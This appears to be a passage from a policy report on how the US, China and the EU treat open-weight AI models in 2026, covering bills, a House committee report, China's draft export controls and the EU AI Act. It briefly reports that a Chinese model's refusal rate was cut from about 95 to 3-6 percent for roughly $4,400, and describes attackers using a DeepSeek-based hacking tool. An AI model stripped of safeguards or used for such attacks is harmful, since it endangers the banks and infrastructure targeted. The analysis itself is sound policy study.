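By September, officials were talking more about competing with Chinese models than about banning them. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the government could sanction Chinese developers found guilty of stealing intellectual property through distillation. On September 15, he told Congress that the United States needed more open-source models to push back against China (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). In the same testimony, he described Anthropic's closed Mythos model as a step toward artificial general intelligence.

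Congress had already started on a bill, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to support the adoption of American open models. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152* dates its introduction to August 27, and the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it on September 1. According to the office of the bill's sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans, the department would also have to publish a comparison of American open models with those of "foreign adversaries" on adoption, cost, capabilities and performance. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) adds that the bill would publicize the risks of Chinese models.

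*Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, replied that the bill exposed deep anxiety in Washington and turned technology into a geopolitical battleground. China's government also promotes its open models for political purposes, so the criticism applies to China too.

Committee approval is an early step, and there is no sign that the bill has become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 AI bills approved by committees had reached the House floor. One of them would require developers of advanced AI to be transparent, report incidents and submit to outside audits. Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The executives of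 the leading companies instead signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on the safety of frontier models on September 29.

Other proposals tried to combine safety with the promotion of American models. Hedlin wanted the government to make safer open-weight models a national priority, so that the rest of the world would not come to rely on less safe Chinese ones. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October, proposed a safe harbor that would legally protect developers of American open-weight models who meet set conditions. The proposal favors developers on the question of responsibility raised by SB 1047.

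The clearest measure adopted since July applies to the government itself. In October the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The ban names only DeepSeek, although Reuters had reported a month earlier that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

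The administration was considering a milder measure for private companies. Reuters reported on November 18 that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites, in the hope that embarrassment would make them stop. According to the story, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), officials wanted to avoid restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. They had not yet sanctioned or restricted any Chinese AI developer over its models.

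### What the House committees found

Garbarino and Moolenaar published a 50-page report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on November 20. They appealed to Trump the same day, hours after he returned from a friendly meeting with China's president, Xi Jinping (The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*). The report's judgments are those of the two chairmen, not of Congress. Their committees had received documents and briefings from three companies, which makes the report one of the few detailed accounts of how American businesses use Chinese weights.

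| Company | What it does with Chinese models | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Runs customized Qwen models for customer support, handling about 80,000 exchanges a day and summarizing about 250,000 cases and calls | Uses servers in the United States and has paid no Chinese developer |
| DoorDash | Has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run | Would need up to six months to replace one of them and could drop most others almost at once |
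| Anysphere | Built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a Moonshot base model | The origin became public only when an outside developer identified it |

Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads over the preceding year on the main platform for sharing open models, according to *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the report. In the ranking the chairmen used, the top American open-weight model came tenth, below six Chinese models. The chairmen concluded that companies choose Chinese models for their cost, customization and nearly frontier performance, and that American developers offer nothing that matches this combination.

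The figures show wide adoption but are weak evidence of how much companies rely on the models. Someone can download a model, test it and abandon it the same afternoon, while a company can serve millions of customers from a single downloaded copy. Reuters also noted that the three most popular models on OpenRouter in October were Chinese, but users of that marketplace can compare prices and switch easily, so cheap models probably do better there than elsewhere. Airbnb told Reuters that its AI "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models", which could be true even with a busy support bot built on Qwen.

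The chairmen's larger claim is that China gives weights away to make other countries dependent on it. House Homeland Security Committee staff collected evidence for this. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Researchers at a state academy wrote of combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Chinese developers lose a lot of money and stay in business partly through state investment and subsidized computing. Some newer licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models.

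This shows that some Chinese officials hope for dependence and that the state helps pay for open models. It is weaker evidence that the state directs particular releases. Moonshot and Alibaba also have commercial reasons to publish, such as winning users who hesitate to send data to China.

The chairmen compare Chinese models to telecom equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned against that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress eventually created a $5 billion program to replace it. The chairmen argue that a model may be harder to find than a radio on a tower because people can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, as in the case of Cursor.

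The comparison is less convincing about how hard the models would be to remove. DoorDash's longest estimate for replacing a model was six months, and it thought most of its other uses could move almost immediately. A downloaded model also needs no spare parts or updates from its maker to keep working. If Moonshot stops publishing, companies lose only the next version, as governments that built on Llama have found. The stronger worry is that American developers of cheap open models will fail in the meantime and leave nothing to switch to. Subsidized competitors could cause that even if no company is locked in.

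### Security risks and the report's recommendations

The chairmen also raised the misuse objection in the report. They cited evidence that someone had reduced the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent for an estimated $4,400. They noted that the model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, five months after Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. They concluded that nobody could still assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in cybersecurity. But a five-month lag is only slightly shorter than six months, and it fits the lags that AISI and Epoch AI had measured.

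Their example of harm comes from South Korea, where an attacker breached several large banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The misuse was serious but well short of a catastrophe. It is an argument against publishing weights only if the attacker relied on a downloaded copy and could not have done the same through an online service.

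Other risks affect ordinary users of Chinese models. Independent researchers found that some of these models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. Running the models on American servers doesn't prevent this, but it greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China, as the committees acknowledged (IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026)).

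The report has 12 recommendations, and Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the main ones. The chairmen want:

- an American initiative to build open-weight models
- a standard for tracing where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product
- a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive parts of critical infrastructure
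- systematic testing of Chinese models

They also proposed sharing information about threats, strengthening defenses and punishing illicit distillation. They appealed to Trump to give American developers of open models federal computing power and to order agencies to use the resulting models. They did not ask for a ban on private use.

The tracing proposals would help even people who don't share the chairmen's view of China. A hospital that buys software ought to know which model is inside it, so that it can respond when researchers find a flaw in that model. A rule that covered only Chinese models wouldn't help the hospital if the flaw were in an American model such as Llama.

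### Sovereignty on both sides

The chairmen's complaint about China resembles what European and Canadian politicians said about the United States in June, after Washington cut off Anthropic's models. In each case a country relies on technology that a foreign government can influence, and its politicians want a domestic alternative. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), one aim of the investigation is to find out whether American strategy keeps companies from having to choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap Chinese ones. A Canadian minister might raise a similar concern about having to choose between the United States and China.

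Both sides of the American debate therefore appeal to sovereignty, one to support open weights and the other to urge caution about them. The signers of the July letter argued that a company with its own copy of a model controls its technology. On that view, Airbnb gained independence when it downloaded Qwen, because neither Alibaba nor OpenAI can now cut it off. The chairmen see dependence on China for the next model. Both are right, because Airbnb controls the copy it has but depends on China for its replacement.

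In 2024, NTIA said one possible benefit of American open weights was that other countries might use them instead of building their own. This resembles the dependence on Chinese models that the chairmen fear. American politicians reply that the two governments are different, because Chinese law requires models to follow the party's line and American law has no equivalent. That difference is a good reason to test Chinese models for censorship and hidden flaws, but it does less to reassure foreign governments about continued access, since only the American government has abruptly cut off their use of a leading model.

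The American side has a practical reason to prefer open weights, because a foreign ministry that no longer trusts a hosted American service may still accept an American model it can download. Restricting exports of closed models works against promoting open ones, because each new restriction makes downloading a Chinese model more attractive.

### Misuse or rivalry

One way to tell which concern motivated a decision is to ask whether officials would have made the same decision about a model from a friendly country.

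| Decision | Same for a friendly country's model? | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| NTIA's advice against restrictions, 2024 | Yes | Misuse, with too little evidence to act |
| SB 1047 and its veto, 2024 | Yes | Misuse, set against the cost to innovation |
| Export rule's exemption, January 2025 | Mostly | Rivalry for closed models, economic benefits for open ones |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | No, it favored American models | Rivalry |
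| Ban on DeepSeek in federal systems, October 2026 | No | Rivalry and the security of federal systems |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act, in committee | No | Rivalry |
| Disclosure of Chinese models, under discussion | No | Rivalry |

Since January 2025, concern about misuse has no longer determined what officials do about published weights, though it still appears in speeches and reports and the House chairmen take it seriously. One reason is that Washington can order Anthropic to switch off a model, as it did in June over a jailbreak, but can't recall GLM-5.3, which has similar abilities and much weaker safeguards. Officials have therefore acted against misuse only where they had control, and have otherwise directed their actions at China.

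Most measures against Chinese models would do little to prevent catastrophic misuse. Restrictions on federal contractors would not reach terrorists, and foreign hackers would ignore disclosure requirements. A company that replaces Qwen with Nemotron in its support bot may become more secure, but others could still download Qwen. Among the House recommendations, threat sharing and stronger defenses would help most against attackers, and they work whichever country the model comes from.

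Promoting American open models could add to the risk. An American model that only matches Kimi gives an attacker almost nothing new, but American developers may have to overtake the Chinese ones to win customers back. In early December the best American open-weight model was 84 days further behind the closed frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro was. A subsidized program that passed Kimi would shorten the time defenders have to prepare, unless the developers also withheld or filtered dangerous abilities. The government could require these safeguards as a condition of its computing power and contracts, which would give it more influence over the release of open weights than it has had since 2024. Neither the Action Plan nor the chairmen's appeal to Trump made federal support depend on tests for biological or cyber misuse.

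## China and the European Union: openness weighed against security

Beijing was reconsidering how freely to supply Chinese models while American politicians argued over who should use them. Most Chinese developers publish their weights. By March 2026 Alibaba's Qwen models were the largest family on Hugging Face, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a report from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China. Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61 percent of use among the top models there in 2026.

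The European Union mostly uses models developed elsewhere. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimates in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* that Mistral, the EU's leading developer, trails the best American and Chinese systems by 6 to 12 months and charges more per token. It puts the EU's share of the world's AI computing at 5 to 6 percent, against roughly 75 percent for the United States.

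China can prevent a dangerous release by forbidding a company to publish the weights. The EU can set conditions for models offered on its market, but it has little power over a foreign developer that ignores them, and Europeans could still download the weights.

### China's offer to developing countries

China set out its case to poorer countries in the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025), which came out of the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. The plan calls AI an "international public good". It promises to help countries in the Global South develop AI "in line with their national conditions", including with joint laboratories, training programs and shared datasets. It also calls for cross-border open-source communities, so that newcomers can start more cheaply and avoid repeating work.

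The plan contains traces of all three arguments for open weights. Respect for national sovereignty is one of its principles, and a passage on more diverse training data comes close to the language argument. On energy, it recommends low-power chips and efficient algorithms but doesn't connect them with sharing models.

The plan offers an open flow only of "non-sensitive" technology, a term it does not define. Its main measure against misuse is a system for tracing the use of AI services, which would not cover downloaded copies of a model.

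Beijing has repeated the offer to developing countries in official documents since 2023, according to Cheung and Wang. A follow-up plan of July 2026 covers data, computing power, open-source development and training, and calls for an open-source ecosystem that is also "secure, and well-governed" (summarized in China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI*, 2026). Cheung and Wang also cite a Chinese professor, Zhang Huibin, who is more explicit than officials about the conditions attached.

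The history of Chinese telecom equipment gives developing countries a reason for caution. According to Lawfare, Ethiopia came to depend on a network from a Chinese supplier, and it took years and a rival Chinese supplier for the country to regain some bargaining power. Open weights are easier to stop using than a telephone network, so the comparison fits best where a government also gets its data center, cloud software and engineers from China.

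### Xi's speech and the July talks

On July 17, 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping told the same annual conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". He also warned that AI was "advancing at a staggering speed" and wanted laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep it secure, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

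*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that observers who heard only an endorsement of openness misread Xi's speech. Xi offered four views on international AI development, starting with openness and shared benefit and moving directly to "ensure security and controllability". The pairing follows a formula he has used since 2014, in which development and security depend on each other. Mandarin generally uses one word for both safety and security, and Chinese officials mean more by "control" than preventing an AI from going rogue. Webster concludes that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness and security.

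He also explains why it had tolerated open releases until then. They put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, attracted investors and talent to start-ups, and undercut expensive American services. They also suited companies that lacked the chips to serve users and train the next model at the same time, because users could run the models on their own hardware.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would end this policy. The best open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and anyone who used one to organize protests would still have to reach people on platforms that the state watches closely. He finds a cyber threat to China's own interests a more plausible trigger, though as of August 2026, when he wrote, that threat evidently hadn't been enough to end the policy.

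On July 7 Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu's international name) to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring the models' public release. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank, compares this to the American order against Anthropic a month earlier, which also arose from worry about hacking.

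Control and growth have pulled Chinese AI policy in different directions since 2017. Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that the emphasis shifts with how Beijing rates its technology and economy. If they are right, success makes openness less likely to last, because a government that thinks it is catching up has more to protect. On October 1, 2026, Fedasiuk predicted in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models would probably not remain free to download.

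### The draft export catalog

Two weeks later, on October 16, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The proposal would ban the export of 14 and require a license for the other 26.

In a published interview, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce explained the AI entries, which cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The ministry would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. It warned that "non-state actors or malicious entities" could turn such technology against infrastructure, defense and government systems. The ministry is making the misuse objection, and it describes much the same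 attackers as Western versions do.

Other entries protect the state or its industries more than the public. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defense or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft also covers the design of advanced AI chips. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) indicates that a model's ranking is a factor. Rankings are a good guide to commercial value but not to danger, since a specialized hacking tool might never appear in a general ranking.

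Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that the draft would also ban the export of techniques for genetically modifying pathogens or strengthening their traits by growing them through many generations. This ban bears directly on biological weapons, but it covers laboratory methods. The ministry gave cyberattacks as its example when it justified its controls on AI.

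For models that contain restricted technology, the ministry's test is whether the technology leaves China. Installing a model on a foreigner's server meets that test, but using the model on a server to answer a foreigner's question does not. The ministry made two large exceptions for openness. The controls would not cover technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Developers who openly publish restricted technology in the future would get an automatic license, which the ministry says it would issue more or less on application.

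### Free services, controlled weights

These rules are of little concern to a ministry that only wants a cheap chatbot, but they are a problem for one that wants its own model, as a comparison of the ways to get a restricted Chinese model shows.

| How a foreign ministry gets the model | Treatment under the draft | Can the supplier cut it off later? |
|---|---|---|
| Online, through an app, a website or its own software | Outside the controls | Yes |
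| On the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Controlled, but eligible for an automatic license | Yes |
| By downloading weights that are already public | Outside the controls | No |
| By downloading weights published later | Controlled, with an automatic license for the developer | No, once downloaded |
| By private agreement, on the ministry's own servers | Controlled, with a license needed | Not the copy, but possibly repairs and updates |

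The Chinese draft would supervise transfers of weights but not online services, even though buyers seeking sovereignty want to stop depending on those services. The US government took the opposite approach in June, when it treated foreigners' use of Anthropic's hosted models as an export. The Chinese rule would have been safer for someone who relied only on online services. Independence from both governments would require weights, which in practice come largely from China.

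Kazakhstan's arrangement with 01.AI for its national model belongs in the table's last row. If the draft takes effect, similar deals involving restricted technology will need Beijing's approval. Licensing closed weights to governments is one of the safer alternatives to publishing them, because few people get a copy, but the draft would subject it to a stricter procedure than publication. That makes sense for industrial policy but is backward if the worry is misuse.

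Countries that adapt published models keep most of what they have. Nobody can recall the Qwen weights behind the national models in Thailand or Uganda, and the draft contains no provision for doing so. Lightweight versions that run on a phone or laptop would also stay outside the controls, which suits small language projects.

The risk is that later versions of the rules will be stricter. An automatic license still requires an application, so the government would learn of each release and have a way to delay or refuse it. Changing "automatic" to "case by case" would be much easier than writing a new law. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reads the draft as Beijing making clear that it can shut off the supply, though it isn't doing so now. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an October analysis by Vivek Chilukuri,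 also treats the draft as a possible shift in China's long-standing support for open weights.

Beijing could also use the controls to reward friendly countries. The commerce ministry promised extra help with technology exports for capacity building among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. A developing country might then get better or earlier access to models by joining. Joining may be worthwhile, but the country's access would be on China's terms, and AI sovereignty is supposed to avoid that kind of dependence.

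The boundary is vaguest for hacking. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is a general-purpose model that can build complete exploits on its own. If the ban on malicious-code technology covers such models, it could stop China's strongest releases, but if it covers only specialized tools, it will miss the models that attackers can most easily download. The ministry says most entries come with specific technical criteria, so the ban's scope may depend on how officials apply them to general-purpose models.

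### What is settled by December

Since October 16, and until the final catalog takes effect, exporters must register before they transfer any of the listed technologies. The rule covers sales of ownership to foreigners, licenses for foreign use, and changes that put the technology under foreign control, including transfers that had begun but not finished. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

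On October 22, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad (ChinaTechNews, *China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). The account said AI companies could continue their commercial work "as usual" (also quoted in Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026). Stan's headline is a little generous, since the companies had completed a registration and the controls were still a proposal. Yuyuan Tantian's report is good evidence of the impression Beijing wanted to give, but weaker evidence of how it will treat a model that officials consider dangerous.

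Continued releases are a better sign. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, more than two weeks after the registration rule began.

The public consultation closed on November 15, the date given in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), and no final catalog seems to have been published by early December. Registration was in force, but the bans, licenses and open-source exceptions were still in draft. A foreign ministry that wants a Chinese model could sensibly download and test the current ones now, since weights already public are the safest category under any likely version of the catalog.

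### The AI Act's exemptions for open models

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024. It places duties on developers of general-purpose models but exempts developers of open models from some of them.

| Duty | Closed model | Open model | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
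| Copyright policy and public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Safety tests, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

A model qualifies as open only if its developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on use, under a license that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. A developer that charges for the model loses the exemption. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a developer also loses it if the license allows only research or requires large companies to negotiate separately. Some of the newer Chinese licenses would fail because they require large companies to negotiate.

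The exemption is based on the idea that publication already provides much of the transparency that paperwork would. But published weights reveal little about the training data, as the law's preamble notes, so open developers still have to summarize their data and respect copyright.

A model has systemic risk if its capabilities are so high that harm could spread across the EU. The law presumes this when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, counting later training stages and the generation of synthetic data. Llama 3.1 405B took almost four times that many. A model with 7 billion parameters would have to train on about 240 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, so small language models fall far below it. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model is harmless.

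Transparency can't justify an exemption here because it doesn't reduce the danger. Publishing a model's documentation doesn't stop the model from helping someone design a pathogen. The preamble lists chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and offensive hacking among the systemic risks, and counts easily removed safeguards as a factor that increases those risks. It also notes that developers may find it harder to comply after releasing an open model, so regulators need early warning. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold.

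A systemic-risk model can still be open. The developer has to assess and reduce the risks, but the law doesn't require permission to publish.

### The 2023 negotiations

This compromise came out of a dispute over sovereignty. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on every developer of a foundation model, open or closed. By autumn, negotiators were discussing heavier duties for only the largest models. In November, France, Germany and Italy rejected even those duties. In a joint paper, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, initially without penalties, and argued that the risks lay in how people apply AI rather than in the technology.

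France had Mistral, founded that spring, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Supporters of the joint position feared that OpenAI and Google could easily absorb the cost of compliance while young European companies could not, leaving Europe to buy from the Americans. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, and Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the company, argued that the law should regulate products rather than the underlying models.

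A fixed legal bill burdens a small company more than a large one. But a threshold based on computing already exempts small developers, so the argument about costs supports a high threshold better than it supports having no binding rules.

Negotiators settled on such a threshold on December 8, 2023. At the time it covered GPT-4, probably Google's Gemini, and no European model. Mistral published the weights of its Mixtral model the same day. Less than three months later, it launched a more capable model, Mistral Large, but kept the weights closed and announced a partnership with Microsoft to sell the model through Microsoft's cloud. Several members of the European Parliament felt misled. The deal shows that helping a European company doesn't necessarily make Europe independent, and that neither guarantees open weights. It doesn't prove that the earlier argument was insincere, since a young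 company needs customers and computing power.

### How the rules stand in 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Under the law's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. It can demand information, test models itself and fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. If the model's weights are open, such an order would take down only the developer's own download page.

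The European Commission's guidelines place little burden on people who adapt models. Someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification used more than a third of the original training computation. INSAIT, the Bulgarian institute that adapted Gemma for Ukrainian, would be far below that threshold.

If a foreign developer releases model weights under a license that clearly excludes the EU, a European company that puts the model into a product on the EU market can become responsible as if it were the developer. A Chinese or American developer that dislikes the EU's rules can therefore shift that responsibility to European companies that use its model. In 2025, Meta excluded European companies from the license for its multimodal Llama 4 models.

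Mistral may now face the stricter rules it once helped to soften. In late October 2026 it released the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Whether the rules apply depends on how much computation the training took, which can't be determined from the parameter count alone. If training used every parameter for every token, it would pass the threshold of 10^25 operations after about 1.7 trillion tokens (10^25 ÷ (6 × 10^12)), which is little by current standards. But developers usually build models of this size as a mixture of experts, which uses only a small part of the model for each token. If 40 billion parameters were active at a time, training would pass the threshold after about 42 trillion tokens.

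If Large 4 were above the threshold, Mistral would have to notify the Commission, test the model for systemic risks, reduce them and report serious incidents, even if the license were fully open. If it were below, Mistral could claim the exemption as long as the license met the conditions. Either way, a European government that downloads the model gets a copy from a company subject to European law, and neither Washington nor Beijing can withdraw it.

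### The Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy and CFG's response

Early in 2026 the European Commission asked the public for evidence on a planned European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy. It presented open source as a way to reduce the EU's dependence on foreign technology and to strengthen its competitiveness and security. The strategy covers software of all kinds, but CFG's response argues that AI needs separate treatment, because open-source software usually becomes safer as more people inspect it, while anyone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards.

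CFG accepts the sovereignty argument conditionally, warning that "uncritical adoption" of Chinese open-weight models would only replace one dependency with another. It recommends preparing Europe for misuse of models it doesn't control while building up European developers. Without that preparation, a single serious incident could discredit openness altogether, as accidents discredited nuclear power. CFG also thinks the EU spends heavily on computing and training but too little on preparing for misuse.

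The money would come from public purchasing. EU governments and agencies spend about 2 trillion euros a year on goods and services, so shifting a thousandth of that to European open-weight developers would give them 2 billion euros in annual revenue without a subsidy. CFG would spread the purchases among several companies instead of relying on Mistral. It also suggests giving open projects priority on the EU's publicly supported computers.

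CFG doesn't want to force agencies to buy open models, because closed ones will probably remain better for many tasks and it thinks a worse service would discredit the idea. This weakens its recommendation. If agencies buy European open models only where these are already good enough, the extra demand may be too small to help the models catch up, but if agencies buy them where they aren't good enough, citizens get worse services. CFG's answer is to start where control matters most, such as cybersecurity, health care and public administration, and to serve small businesses with lighter models. By its figures, only 17 percent of Europe's small and medium-sized businesses use AI.

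To address safety, CFG proposes the same tiered release as Özcan and colleagues, who work there. Government safety institutes would set the thresholds. Each developer now decides alone, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

CFG would use public purchasing to pursue both aims. A public buyer choosing between two equally capable models would prefer the one with published safety assessments. This preference would reward careful European developers, and perhaps foreign ones that want European contracts. It would not affect developers that don't sell to governments, and attackers could still download their models.

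CFG's less familiar suggestion is to protect specialized data. Fine-tuning a model for a dangerous purpose requires suitable examples, which in fields such as biosecurity are often harder to get than the model itself. Protecting this data could reduce the risk from every open-weight model, including Chinese ones, without restricting how a translation project or a tax office uses them.

### Where misuse counted and where industry did

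China and the EU both address misuse in their rules. China's draft names the attackers it is meant to stop, and would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and of methods for enhancing pathogens. The EU's law ends the exemption for open models at the capability level where lawmakers thought catastrophic misuse became plausible.

Elsewhere, industrial aims shaped policy. In China's draft, they explain the entries on chips and solar cells, the freedom for paid online services, and probably the easy licensing of open releases, which have won Chinese companies users around the world. The commerce ministry also cited security for the solar entries, because solar cells are used in defense and space, but there is little risk that a stranger will misuse a solar factory. In Europe, industrial aims shaped the 2023 threshold, which no European company had yet reached, and inspired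 the Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy. The CFG response tries to bring concern about misuse back into that strategy, but it is a think tank's proposal.

The climate argument played no visible part in any of these decisions. Sovereignty was the most influential argument. Mistral's supporters used it to oppose rules on models, while Beijing uses its own version to justify keeping some control over the weights it releases.

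The hard case for both China and the EU would be a Chinese developer that wants to publish a model as dangerous as those Anthropic and Meta have held back. China's commerce ministry would have to decide whether to grant a license that is supposed to be automatic. The European Commission should hear about the model before its release if the developer obeys the law, and it could demand tests, but it has no power to approve or refuse the release in advance.
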